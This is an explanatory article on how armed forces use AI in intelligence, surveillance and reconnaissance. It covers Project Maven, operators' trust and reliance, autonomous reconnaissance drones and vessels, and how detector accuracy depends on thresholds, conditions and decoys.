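# AI decision support in military intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, and how operators come to trust it

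## What military surveillance systems do and what it means to trust one

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the military work of collecting information about an area or an adversary and making it useful to a commander. Surveillance means watching a place, person or object systematically, often for a long time. Reconnaissance means going out to get a particular piece of information, such as whether a road is open or a hill is occupied. The sensors include satellites, drones, radio listening posts and foot patrols that report what they passed.

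Armed forces now use artificial intelligence in this work to steer sensors, pick out objects in video and radio signals, and assemble the picture a commander uses to make decisions. Most of these tools are decision support systems, which is software that provides information, estimates or options to the person making the decision. The operator is the person who works directly with the software, such as a sensor operator, an imagery analyst or a watchstander at a console. The commander has the authority to act on the information from operators and systems.

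Their use raises three questions. What does the AI do between the sensor and the commander? How do operators come to trust it, or stop trusting it? And does the trust they develop in a system used for surveillance extend to weapons?

### From the sensor to the commander

The UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine publication *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023) divides ISR into five steps: task, collect, process, exploit and disseminate. An invented example shows who does each step. A commander with troops in a valley suspects that the enemy is hiding a truck-mounted missile launcher in the hills above. A patrol drone is available.

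Tasking turns the commander's concern into an order to collect information. Staff who manage collection requirements check that the request is valid, that nobody has already collected the answer, and that some sensor could realistically find it. They rank it against every other request and match it to a sensor. A launcher, for example, is visible to a camera, gives off heat, may transmit by radio, and appears on moving-target radar when it moves. Once these staff have decided what to collect, collection operations staff choose the drone, time and route. A collection management authority above both groups rules on what the force may collect under law and policy. There is rarely enough equipment for every request, so the collection manager assigns it in order of priority until none is left. Assigning a drone to this valley for an evening therefore leaves another unit's request unmet.

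During collection, the crew fly the drone and its sensor operator points the camera. They seldom search without some indication of where to look. For example, a radar aircraft watching the wider region may detect something moving along a hill track and cue the drone towards it. A cue indicates that a place or object deserves a closer look, not necessarily that it is a target. British doctrine uses "cueing" only for one sensor guiding another, usually under an arrangement that planners made before the flight, whereas a "tip" goes to every relevant unit and obliges none of them to act. The drone also films things nobody asked for, such as farm traffic, a market and other roads. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, most platforms collect more of this incidental material than of what the mission requested, and under the traditional way of working most of it is deleted or goes unused.

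Processing turns the raw data into a form that people can use. For the drone, that means video an analyst can play, with a time and position attached to each frame, and machines do most of this work. An intercepted conversation might need a linguist to listen to it.

Exploitation is the step at which an analyst works out what the video shows. The doctrine describes four levels of increasing detail. The analyst detects that something is there, recognises it broadly as a motor vehicle, classifies it more narrowly as a heavy truck, and identifies its exact type with higher confidence, in this case a particular model of launcher. The analyst attaches a level of confidence to the observation and then adds context that affects its meaning, such as whether the launcher is parked in a shed or has just left and is driving towards a known firing site with friendly troops in range. The analyst may then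 forecast that it could fire within the hour, or ask for more collection if the picture is too poor to tell.

Dissemination gets the finding to whoever needs it. A warning to the troops in the valley has to go out in near real time, perhaps as one line in a chat window. A fuller report on how the enemy moves its launchers can take weeks. The same observation can serve three groups: operations staff who want to move people out of danger, intelligence staff who are studying the enemy's missile force, and targeting staff who want coordinates precise enough for a strike.

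In real operations, these steps overlap and repeat, and a drone with enough computing power on board can do some of the exploitation before the video reaches the ground. Other forces divide the work differently. The U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 2-0 Intelligence* combines collection, processing and exploitation in one stage, puts analysis and production in another, and has evaluation and feedback running throughout.

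### Why armed forces brought in AI

Exploitation has for years been the weak point in this chain. During the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the Pentagon bought drones with high-resolution cameras much faster than it could find people to watch the footage. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then a senior defence intelligence official, complained that analysts spent 80 percent of their time on mundane and administrative tasks connected with staring at video. Analysts typically typed what they saw into a spreadsheet by hand, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017). Shanahan said in a speech that hiring another 1,000 analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017). He led the programme that these remarks justified, so the 80 percent figure is best read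 as an official's estimate.

That programme was Project Maven, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work founded in April 2017. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), limited its first task to augmenting or automating the processing, exploitation and dissemination of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State. The software was to detect objects, classify them and raise alerts. Before it reached the field, Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the team, spoke of 38 classes of object and hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*.

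The volume of data has kept growing. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the American agency for imagery and maps, took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023. According to its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, geospatial data could triple over five to ten years as government and commercial satellites come into service. British doctrine gives the same reason in general terms: human analytical capacity is finite, and a linguist can follow only one conversation at a time, while software could handle many.

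The doctrine also claims that machines can scale with the data "without degradation in performance", but American experience has been less encouraging. In August 2024 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, told a Georgetown University conference that the numbers of models and detections had grown so much that the system was starting to slow down wherever computing power had stayed at its 2017 level (Breaking Defense, 2024). By May 2025 he was talking about millions of detections a day and about using AI to sift them. Software that finds objects relieves analysts of watching video, but a person or another piece of software must then sort a very long list of objects.

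### Informing, nominating and engaging

AI can play three roles in the story of the launcher, and they differ in how much remains for a person to decide.

A surveillance system can inform human decisions. The software draws a box around a vehicle in the drone's video and labels it a possible launcher. An analyst decides whether the label is right, and a commander decides how to respond, for example by moving the troops, sending another drone or waiting.

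A surveillance system can nominate a target, such as a particular vehicle, by proposing it for attack, probably with coordinates and perhaps with a suggested weapon. The nomination always needs approval from a person with the authority to give or refuse it.

A system can also select and engage targets itself. The force sends an armed drone into the hills, the drone's software finds a vehicle that matches a launcher, and the drone strikes it, though no one approved an attack on that vehicle. Such a drone is an autonomous weapon, which is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

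Krause (2021) reports in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* that the UK Ministry of Defence defines an autonomous system by its ability to take a high-level instruction and choose a course of action without depending on human oversight, although a human may still oversee it. An unarmed drone that plans its own search of the hills would qualify, so an autonomous system need not be a weapon. Krause treats autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on how people command the machine, which decisions they delegate to it, and how mature and reliable it is.

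The same detection software could serve all three roles, which differ in the step that follows its output. A programme can also move from one role towards another while keeping its name. In 2017 Cukor said that AI would not be selecting a target in combat "any time soon". Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, described Maven as his agency's "marquee targeting program of record", but insisted that positive identification of a target belongs to the president, the secretary of defense and those to whom they delegate the authority to engage. Both statements can be true, but they show why people dispute where informing ends and nominating begins.

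### Trust and reliance

According to the conference paper *Trust Us*, most of the definitions of trust that AI researchers cite come from two papers. One is Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in the journal *Human Factors*, which defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In the hills above the valley, the agent is the software that looks for launchers, and the goal is to find the launcher before it fires. The situation is uncertain because the analyst cannot check every frame. The vulnerability falls mostly on other people: the troops within range if the software misses the launcher, and the driver of an ordinary lorry if the software mislabels the lorry.

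Some writers object to using the word "trust" for machines, because trust between people normally involves a belief in the other party's goodwill, and software has none. Joanna Bryson goes further and argues that nobody needs to trust an AI, because engineers can build it for accountability and the rest of us can hold humans to account when it fails. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, accept that software has no motives but keep the word in a weaker sense, to mean positive expectations about how the system will perform. This seems workable, because analysts do have expectations of the software, and those expectations affect what they do, whatever we call them.

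A system is trustworthy to the extent that it merits those expectations in the conditions at hand. Trust is the operator's attitude towards the system, and making the system more trustworthy does not automatically correct that attitude. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed American military research on human-machine teams and found that it had concentrated on engineering more transparent, reliable or explainable systems, with less study of trust itself. CSET considers this engineering work necessary but not sufficient, since a person's attitude also depends on temperament, past experience and the situation. It also cautions that much of the research on trust in machines concerns older automation and expert systems, with notably less on AI.

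Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it. Lee and See describe a chain from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to actions, in which trust is an attitude and reliance is an action. Other factors, including workload, lack of time and the operator's confidence in their own skill, affect whether trust leads to reliance. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), also much cited, define trust later in the chain, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. *Trust Us* connects the two definitions through risk. A person weighs their attitude of trust against the danger they perceive, and forms an intention to rely or not.

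So an analyst can decide not to rely on the launcher software without trusting it any less. Suppose she has worked with it for months and expects it to be right. If a vehicle is ninety seconds from tree cover and the software needs two minutes to run, she looks for herself. If the software flags the vehicle in time but the next step is a strike close to a village, she goes back through the video by eye because a mistake would be so serious.

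The reverse also happens. On a night shift, another analyst has six video feeds and thinks the software is poor in wooded country. He cannot watch all six, so he watches one and leaves the other five to software he does not trust, because otherwise nobody would watch them. The difference between using a system and trusting it matters when reading official claims. Whitworth said in 2025 that Maven had 20,000 active users, which is evidence of use but little evidence of what those users think of the system or whether they had a choice.

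Calibrated trust is trust that matches how well the system performs in the conditions at hand. Lee and See call too much trust overtrust and too little distrust, and they add two finer measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely trust follows changes in the system's ability. An analyst has poor resolution if the software becomes much worse and his trust barely changes. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and circumstances or to the system as a whole. In an invented example, nine in ten of the software's launcher alerts are correct over open desert but only four in ten over wooded hills. An analyst who trusts every alert to the same moderate degree trusts the software too little in the desert and too much in the hills, but might still look well calibrated on average.

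Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is rejecting output that is accurate enough to use. These terms are similar to the older terms misuse and disuse, which Lee and See illustrate with civilian examples. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

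Behaviour alone does not show whether an analyst is making either error. An analyst who dismisses six alerts in ten may be judging them correctly if six in ten are false. The use of the alert matters as much as its accuracy, because it determines how much harm a false alert does. Software that is right four times in ten is well worth following when an alert only swings a camera round, since a false one wastes perhaps a minute of flying. If the same software nominated targets, six of every ten vehicles it proposed for attack would be the wrong ones. Acting on every alert would be sensible when the alerts steered a camera, but would show automation bias when they proposed strikes.

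## Autonomy aboard reconnaissance aircraft, drones and vessels

In the launcher example, a crew flew the drone and pointed its camera over a radio link. Most of the U.S. Navy's uncrewed craft still work this way, under a controller's constant attention, according to AFCEA's *The U.S. Navy Breaks New Ground With Unmanned Autonomy*. This takes more people than a crowded ship can easily house, and it confines the craft to places where the link works. Onboard software can make some of the crew's choices, but people then see less of how it makes them.

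### What the software decides on board

In his master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Using a Functional Architecture to Identify Human-Automation Trust Needs and Design Requirements*, Johnson (2016) breaks a hypothetical drone's reconnaissance flight into small functions. The drone has no continuous link to its ship, so its software has to do most of what an aircrew would do.

Route planning starts from the area to search, the drone's position, the time left and any priority zones. The software looks for the best path and sends it to the flight controls as a search pattern. "Best" could mean the most area covered, the least time spent or the safest distance from other vessels, and Johnson warns that the designer and the user may define it differently. A good plan also fails if the platform's estimate of its position is wrong. For example, when an enemy interferes with GPS, a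 boat can follow the planned pattern in the wrong part of the sea.

Sensor-control software works from a list of things to look for, the returns so far and the time available. It chooses which sensor to use, where to point it, in what mode and for how long, then sends commands to the radar or camera. Each choice limits what else the sensor can detect, since a camera zoomed in on one hull cannot sweep the horizon. Changing the mode, such as a radar's scan rate or a camera's zoom, also changes what the sensor can detect. The usual failure is that the sensor is pointed elsewhere, or is in the wrong mode, when something important passes.

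Detection software compares what the sensors receive with a threshold or a stored pattern. In Johnson's design, a radar echo counts as a detection if it is strong enough, while the camera software scans for contrasting shapes or colours. The radio receiver registers a detection only if a signal matches a library the crew loaded before the flight. The software records the position, time and sensor for each detection. Detectors raise false alarms and miss real objects, at rates that depend on the model and the conditions. A vessel that keeps its transmitters off, or uses a signal that isn't in the library, produces no radio detection.

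The platform must then select what to send. Federal News Network reported from a webinar with the Army's AI Task Force that drones on a battlefield are likely to have restricted communications and must draw conclusions on the spot. In a hypothetical case where a camera produces 5 megabits a second and the link carries 50 kilobits a second, an hour of video takes a hundred hours to send. The software therefore ranks its detections and images and sends only what the link can carry, perhaps a line of text and one cropped picture. If it ranks them badly, an important picture stays on board and the operator may never know about it.

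When the link drops, the software has to decide whether to carry on, move to where it can regain contact, or go home. It uses the fuel and time left, its standing instructions and the ship's last known position, which may be out of date, to produce a command to manoeuvre. It can fail by staying too long, which delays urgent reports, or by abandoning the search too early. In a mesh network, each craft relays messages for the others, so one that cannot reach the ship directly may still reach it through its neighbours.

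### A mission without a link

Johnson began with a job that crewed helicopters already do, in which a warship on the open ocean sends an MH-60R over the horizon to find and identify other vessels. The aircrew keep working beyond radio range, and when they have something to report they climb or fly back into contact. They can also say how sure they are. A remotely piloted drone cannot replace them because it needs a continuous control link. Johnson therefore worked out what a drone would have to do alone, and what the ship's crew would have to know to trust it appropriately.

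Such a flight might go as follows, with invented times and distances. Before launch, the ship's crew load an intelligence brief, a database of ships that might be in the area, and a zone around their own ship that no unknown vessel should enter undetected. They also add a rule that marks any vessel heading for the zone at more than 15 knots as a contact of interest. The drone takes off, receives one late change to its search area, and loses the link at 14:00.

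The drone works out a search pattern and starts to fly it. At 14:20 the radar picks up an echo. The software records the position, time and sensor, and labels the contact for tracking. Six minutes later the contact has moved two nautical miles, so it is travelling at 20 knots, and its course leads into the zone. That satisfies the rule, so the drone leaves its search pattern and flies to where the camera has a clear view. The software rules out database entries that don't fit the data already collected on the contact, then uses the image to work out the type (a surface vessel), the class (a patrol boat) and, if possible, the individual ship. No entry matches well enough to name the contact, so the software prepares a report with the closest matches. The drone flies towards the ship's last known position until the link returns, and transmits the report at 14:55.

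The drone made these choices alone but within limits that people set. In Johnson's design, it cannot create a mission for itself, the loaded data determine which zones matter, and its work stops before targeting. The drone stores the contact's track, the image and the data behind the identification, but the ship's crew receive only the contact report. By then the drone has left the area, so they cannot ask for another look.

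Johnson counted 37 functions involved in searching for, detecting, tracking and identifying a vessel. He called 25 of them non-reasoning, such as writing a position to a database, calculating a speed or operating a sensor. The other 12 are reasoning functions, which replace judgements that an aircrew would make, such as choosing a search pattern, recognising a ship in an image or deciding that two sensors have found the same object. A calculated speed needs little explanation as long as the crew know that the sensors were working, but a claim that the vessel is a patrol boat needs reasons. Lee and See had suggested showing an algorithm's intermediate results as it runs, but nobody can watch them without a link, so Johnson put the explanation into the report.

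For the patrol boat, the report would therefore include:

- the image, the features the software used to identify the vessel, how many there were, and the loaded data they matched
- the sensor behind each fact, with a label on facts merged from several sensors and the reason for merging them
- the characteristics that made the vessel a contact of interest
- the search pattern and the viewing position, with the reasons for choosing them
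- the working status of every sensor

All the data loaded into the drone would also carry a mission number, which would explain the late change of search area. Without it, an operator might receive a report from somewhere the drone had no apparent reason to be, assume the drone was faulty and stop using it.

Johnson deliberately left out lists of every possible ship and of every decision about whether a detection was new, because he thought either could confuse the crew. He derived these requirements from earlier research on trust and from his own analysis of the mission. They are design proposals, since nobody built the drone and no crew used its report. Experiments would have to test whether so much explanation would help a busy watchstander.

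### When the sensor never looked

If the software calls a trawler a patrol boat, somebody can correct the mistake from the picture in the report. If it misses a boat that the camera filmed, an analyst can find the boat later, provided the drone kept the footage. But if the camera never pointed at the boat, there is no picture, rejected detection or low confidence score to find. A stretch of sea that the drone searched and found empty can look the same to the operator as one it never searched.

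This affects what the operator should believe. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a hostile boat is in a zone, and that if it is there, it is equally likely to be anywhere in the zone. The drone's sensors find a boat nine times in ten when they look in the right place, and they never raise a false alarm. If the drone covers the whole zone and reports nothing, the chance that a boat is there falls to about 9 percent. If it covers only four-fifths of the zone and reports nothing, the chance is still about 22 percent, and if there is a boat, there is about a 71 percent chance that it is in the unsearched fifth. An operator who wrongly assumes full coverage will think the zone is much safer than it is and won't know where to send the next aircraft.

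Johnson's requirement to report the search pattern would help, but in his model the drone sends the pattern only in a contact report, after it has found and identified a vessel. If the drone found nothing, it would send no record of where it had looked, and the thesis does not work out what the crew should get from it after it lands.

The route also doesn't fully show what the drone searched. The drone may have flown every leg with the camera zoomed in too far or the radar in use for something else. To know what it covered, an operator would need to know where each sensor pointed, what mode it was in, and whether it was working. A map marking the unsearched areas would probably be more useful than a log.

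These data also have to be stored. The military usually reserves detailed recording for aircraft in test programmes, according to *Developing the Human Machine Teaming (HMT) Ecosystem* (MacAllister, Nicolas and colleagues, 2023), a paper by engineers from defence companies and an Air Force test commander. Operational aircraft can record small subsets of data, but typically too little to troubleshoot a technical problem afterwards. The paper, which is about combat drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, argues for making detailed data retrievable from every aircraft. If a surveillance drone kept equally limited records, investigators would have to guess where its sensors had pointed.

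The difficulty remains even when the link stays up. In *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, Visser (2026) imagines an MQ-4C Triton, a large maritime surveillance drone, that reorders its own sensor tasks when hostile ships appear, with a mission commander evaluating the new order. Visser expects that indicators of track quality and clear explanations of the priorities would build trust. But track quality describes the ships the sensors are following, so the commander would also need to see which tasks had moved down the list and how long ago any sensor had last covered those areas.

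### The U-2 flight of December 2020

On 15 December 2020 the U.S. Air Force let software called ARTUµ decide how to divide the use of the radar aboard a U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance plane. During a simulated missile strike, the radar had to serve both ARTUµ's search for enemy launchers and the pilot's watch for hostile aircraft. Developers had trained ARTUµ in more than half a million simulated runs, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AI Copilot*, and the scenario pitted it against another algorithm. Breaking Defense reported that the mission lasted two and a half hours.

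The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Takes Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane’s Sensors* (2020) quotes Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, who wrote that the ARTUµ software made the final decisions on whether to use the radar to search for missiles or to protect the aircraft, "with no pilot override". The software had complete control of the radar but no access to other subsystems. This limited the harm a bad decision could do to the rest of the aircraft, but it would not have helped the pilot if the software kept the radar on launchers while a fighter approached.

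Roper said ARTUµ had served as mission commander. The pilot, whom the Air Force identified only by the callsign Vudu, called its role "very narrow" and said that it did its own tasks well but that the pilot was still mostly in command. The pilot's description fits the published details better. The War Zone pointed out that the U-2 does not normally carry a traditional air-search radar, so it is also unclear which radar the pilot and ARTUµ shared.

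In its statement, the Air Force said that the pilot and the software achieved the mission's objectives, but not how many simulated launchers there were, how many ARTUµ found, or how a pilot working alone would have done. The flight is good evidence that software can run a radar on a military aircraft in the air, but we can learn little from it about how well ARTUµ divided the radar's time. In 2023 MacAllister and colleagues wrote that another Pentagon project for managing sensors, Smart Sensor, had so far run only in isolated or developmental settings.

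### Surveillance vessels since 2021

Uncrewed vessels have had much longer trials. The U.S. Navy created Task Force 59 in Bahrain in September 2021 to test commercial drones and AI in Middle Eastern waters. By October 2023 it had logged 55,000 operating hours with about 15 types of drone, according to Nextgov's *Navy’s 2-year-old robot task force eyes more AI* (2023). Some of the vessels could stay at sea for months and radio surveillance data back to the fleet. In 2022 Iranian forces twice tried to capture some of them.

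These hours show that the craft can endure at sea, but they are weaker evidence about onboard judgement. Ocean News' *Digital Horizon* reports that at the 2022 exercise of that name, the task force combined computer vision and software for spotting unusual behaviour on one display in its operations centre. NAVCENT's *Task Force 59 Completes Digital Horizon Event* reports that the exercise also improved the task force's ability to relay imagery to command centres through a mesh network when normal communications were unavailable.

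A year later, Captain Colin Corridan, the task force's commander, was still trying to get the AI to spot items of concern in the drones' data and raise an alert. He hoped one sailor could then control up to 100 drones, instead of a handful. At that ratio, the sailor would depend almost entirely on alerts and would probably not check a drone that sent none.

Navigation has advanced further, at least in the public record. Task Group 59.1, a test unit that the Navy activated in January 2024, sent small boats into the Red Sea in 2025 to observe normal patterns of traffic. Each carried equipment to find its true position during GPS jamming, though the Navy would not say how it worked, according to Military Times' *Inside the Navy task group testing drone boats in the Red Sea* (2025). The unit's commander, Lieutenant Luis Echeverria, said of its first deployment of a boat called the Lightfish,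 "We failed." After changes to the boat and its operating procedures, it sailed 600 nautical miles in 17 days, averaging about one and a half knots.

A 2025 demonstration by the U.S. Joint Staff moved more of the detection on board. Three boats carried visible-light and infrared cameras, marine radar and software that processed the data locally. When one boat detected and confirmed a simulated threat vessel, it sent a message over a mesh network, and all three accelerated to intercept it. George Galdorisi, a director at a Navy research centre who wants more such trials, described the demonstration in AFCEA. He calls the result a significant breakthrough but does not say how many vessels the system missed or misidentified, and he accepts that one demonstration will not convince everybody.

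The 2026 exercises were more modest, and people still did much of the work. In February, Task Force 66, a similar unit under the Sixth Fleet, launched a Lightfish off the Seychelles to test it in open ocean with limited connectivity, according to U.S. Sixth Fleet's *Lightfish Unmanned Vessel First Joint Maritime Launch* (2026). U.S. Sixth Fleet's *U.S., Cameroon Boost Maritime Security with Unmanned Systems During Obangame Express 2026* (2026) reports that during a May exercise in Cameroon, operators on shore used Lightfish boats to detect and identify simulated threats.

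The U.S. Army also used surveillance boats that year to escort a supply vessel into a Philippine port. The boats steered themselves, used onboard sensors to identify possible threats and sent what they observed to personnel on land, according to Military Times' *US Army tests autonomous boats during Philippine exercise* (2026). A soldier from the unit said they met the ship about six miles out and brought it to port. An industry representative claimed that the boats had shortened the commander's decision-making "from hours to seconds", but the article gives no timings to support this.

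Some vessels have moved from trials into regular use. In August 2026 the Navy awarded Saildrone, which makes wind-powered surveillance boats, $16.3 million to keep its Voyager fleet working in the Caribbean and Eastern Pacific. *US Navy, Saildrone to use unmanned systems in expanded counternarcotics role* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the award followed news that a Voyager had helped the Navy seize more than $81 million worth of cocaine. The seizure is evidence that the boats can help find a smuggler, but judging how thoroughly they search would also require knowing how many smugglers they missed, which is much harder to count.

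That autumn the 42-metre Seahawk became the first large uncrewed vessel to deploy with a carrier group when it sailed with the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt, according to The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026). When the Navy received it in 2021, it was unarmed and mainly meant to carry surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. The Navy has not released the vessel's current configuration, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*, so although commanders will let it sail with a carrier, little is known from the deployment about which surveillance decisions they leave to it.

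## How AI turns imagery and signals into detections

Even when a sensor is pointed at the right place, a person or software still has to find the launcher in the recording. Software that does this is called a detector. In Johnson's design, the drone's radio receiver compared signals with a library that people had loaded. Developers now more often train a model on examples than write rules by hand, a shift that *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes across military decision support. A trained detector can find objects that would be very hard to describe in a rule, but it is dependable only on material that resembles its examples.

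### From labelled images to an alert

The examples need labels, so people draw a box around each object in an image and name it. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on Project Maven, told The Wire China that the Maven team first gave this job to volunteers from the armed services. They labelled inconsistently, and some were so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images. The team then tried a series of companies, with varying success, and NGA now has a $700 million contract out for labelling alone. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book.

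Developers then train a model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. They repeatedly run the images through it, measure how far its output is from the labels, and adjust the values to reduce the error. They keep some labelled images out of training so they can test the model on new pictures. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, compares training to the way a child learns, calling every truck a car at the age of one and perhaps knowing the brands by three. More examples help a model make finer distinctions, but only up to a point.

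The software divides each new image into regions, and the model gives every region a score for each type of object. A patch of hillside might score 0.83 for "launcher" and 0.12 for "lorry". For radio signals, the software can chart the strength of each frequency over time, and a model then scores parts of the chart much as it would score parts of a photograph.

Someone also has to set a threshold, say 0.7. If a region scores above it, the software raises an alert, usually a box on the analyst's screen with a label, a time and a position. The analyst looks at the image, perhaps compares it with earlier ones of the same place, and accepts or rejects the alert. That decision can become a new training label, and NGA wants more of this feedback to reach its models. But analysts mostly review alerts, so their feedback will correct many false alarms and few misses.

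A score of 0.9 means a 90 percent chance of being right only if someone has tested the model on similar images and found that nine in ten of the regions with that score contained the object.

### Missed launchers and false alarms

Lowering the threshold finds more launchers and raises more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Three measures describe the result for an area that the software has cut into image tiles:

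- Sensitivity = launcher tiles that raise an alert ÷ all launcher tiles
- False-alarm rate = tiles without a launcher that raise an alert ÷ all tiles without a launcher
- Precision = correct alerts ÷ all alerts

Suppose 50 of 10,000 tiles contain a launcher. These numbers, like those in the table below, are hypothetical. With a sensitivity of 90 percent, the detector finds 45 launchers and misses five. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it also raises about 100 false alerts on the 9,950 tiles without a launcher. Only 45 of about 145 alerts are correct, so precision is 31 percent.

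| Setting | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 98% | 5% | 49 | 1 | 498 | 9% |
| Middle threshold | 90% | 1% | 45 | 5 | 100 | 31% |
| High threshold | 70% | 0.1% | 35 | 15 | 10 | 78% |
| Middle threshold, in snow | 60% | 3% | 30 | 20 | 299 | 9% |

The best threshold depends on how the alerts will be used. The low threshold produces hundreds of false alarms, which might be acceptable for alerts that only steer a camera but not for alerts that propose strikes.

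The last row shows a change that nobody chose. The threshold is the same, but snow has covered the launchers and changed the look of everything around them. The detector finds fewer launchers and raises three times as many false alarms, so precision falls from 31 percent to about 9 percent.

Precision also depends on how common launchers are in the area. If *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the share of tiles that contain a launcher, then

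precision = *s* × *p* ÷ (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

With the middle threshold in clear weather, precision would be 4 percent if five tiles in 10,000 held a launcher and 91 percent if 1,000 did. An analyst searching a whole province will therefore get a far higher share of false alerts than one using the same software to search a valley where radar has already detected suspicious movement.

An accuracy figure can hide all of this. If accuracy means the share of tiles the software gets right, the middle setting is 99 percent accurate in clear weather and 97 percent accurate in snow, which sounds like a minor loss. But by this measure, a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.5 percent accurate.

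### When conditions differ from the training data

Snow is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in. A change in the sensor can reduce accuracy as much as a change in the weather. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported on a test of an experimental target-recognition program that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described in 2021. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the ground at an angle. When it then had to find several missiles in data from a second sensor, pointed almost straight down, it was right about 25 percent of the time.

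The 90 percent in the title was the program's confidence score, not a measured success rate. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. He found the misplaced confidence more worrying than the low accuracy, and for an analyst it probably is, because a high score discourages double-checking.

Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, attributes such failures to training data with too much from one vantage point and too little from others. Filling the gap with real images is difficult because Chinese and Russian missiles are much harder to photograph from many angles than pedestrians and streetlights. Developers increasingly generate artificial images from real ones, but these may differ from real pictures in ways that affect the model.

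Maven's models also became less accurate outside the desert. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models that had 70 percent success rates in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson gave The Wire China a similar figure for the Philippines, 30 percent or lower. In Ukraine in 2022, the models failed on objects in snow and could not distinguish tanks with their turrets blown off from intact ones. Detection scores there fell to between 10 and 30 percent.

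The algorithms improved after American staff gathered more satellite images, including some of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and the suppliers trained new versions. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson talks of retraining overnight, but she told The Wire China that the recovery took time. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of her book, writes that the Americans were frequently passing "points of interest" to Ukraine by May, about three months after the invasion. The tank column presumably helped because analysts could label it with little doubt. A force looking for a few hidden launchers would have far fewer examples it could label with such confidence.

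Detection at sea has other difficulties. Some detectors use video from a single camera on a boat, and a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. In 2023 the Maven effort began collecting images of Chinese vessels, and the resulting algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but Manson said in 2026 that accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be".

An enemy, unlike snow or spray, can adapt to the detector. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, lists decoys and dense foliage among the things that hinder Maven. Camouflage makes a launcher look more like its surroundings, which lowers the detector's score for it and causes misses. A decoy raises the score of something harmless and causes false alarms.

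Decoys are especially hard to filter out by changing the threshold. Suppose the enemy adds 100 decoys to the 50 launchers, and they score just as highly as the real ones. At the middle threshold, 90 of the decoys raise alerts, and precision falls from 31 percent to 19 percent. At the high threshold, it falls from 78 percent to about 30 percent. No threshold can be expected to do better than one in three, since there are two decoys for every launcher. Telling them apart would require another kind of evidence, such as engine heat or a radio transmission.

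### What the published figures measure

Published accuracy figures for military detectors are scarce, and most are old. Maven's first detector was deployed to the Middle East in December 2017 to analyze video from ScanEagle drones. A week into combat trials, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which cites Defense One. But Kraus writes that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time.

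Both figures could be right if they come from different places, or if the 80 percent is the share of objects found and Kraus's figure means a precision below 50 percent. At the middle setting in the table, the detector finds 90 percent of objects, yet more than two-thirds of its alerts are wrong. A detector like that can still provide useful cues. Kraus reports that during one live raid, an early Maven algorithm picked out someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed.

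The best-known comparison with human analysts comes from tests with the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which Bloomberg reported in 2024. Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time and the corps's analysts 84 percent, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's report. The summary also reports that Maven's success rate dropped outside desert conditions. It doesn't give false-alarm rates or say how long the analysts had, so we can't judge from these figures which would be more useful under a heavy workload.

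Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team also struggled to test whether algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The team argued that the comparison was unfair as well, since an algorithm could search areas that no human could cover and pass its finds to a person for checking. The Modern War Institute similarly says that algorithms can search more than people can but are not necessarily more accurate.

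This is a reasonable argument for using a less accurate detector. Suppose 84 and 60 percent are both sensitivities, and the analysts have time to look at only a fifth of the images. They would find about 17 percent of the objects in the whole area, while the software would find 60 percent. But somebody would still have to check its false alarms, which could use up the time the software saved.

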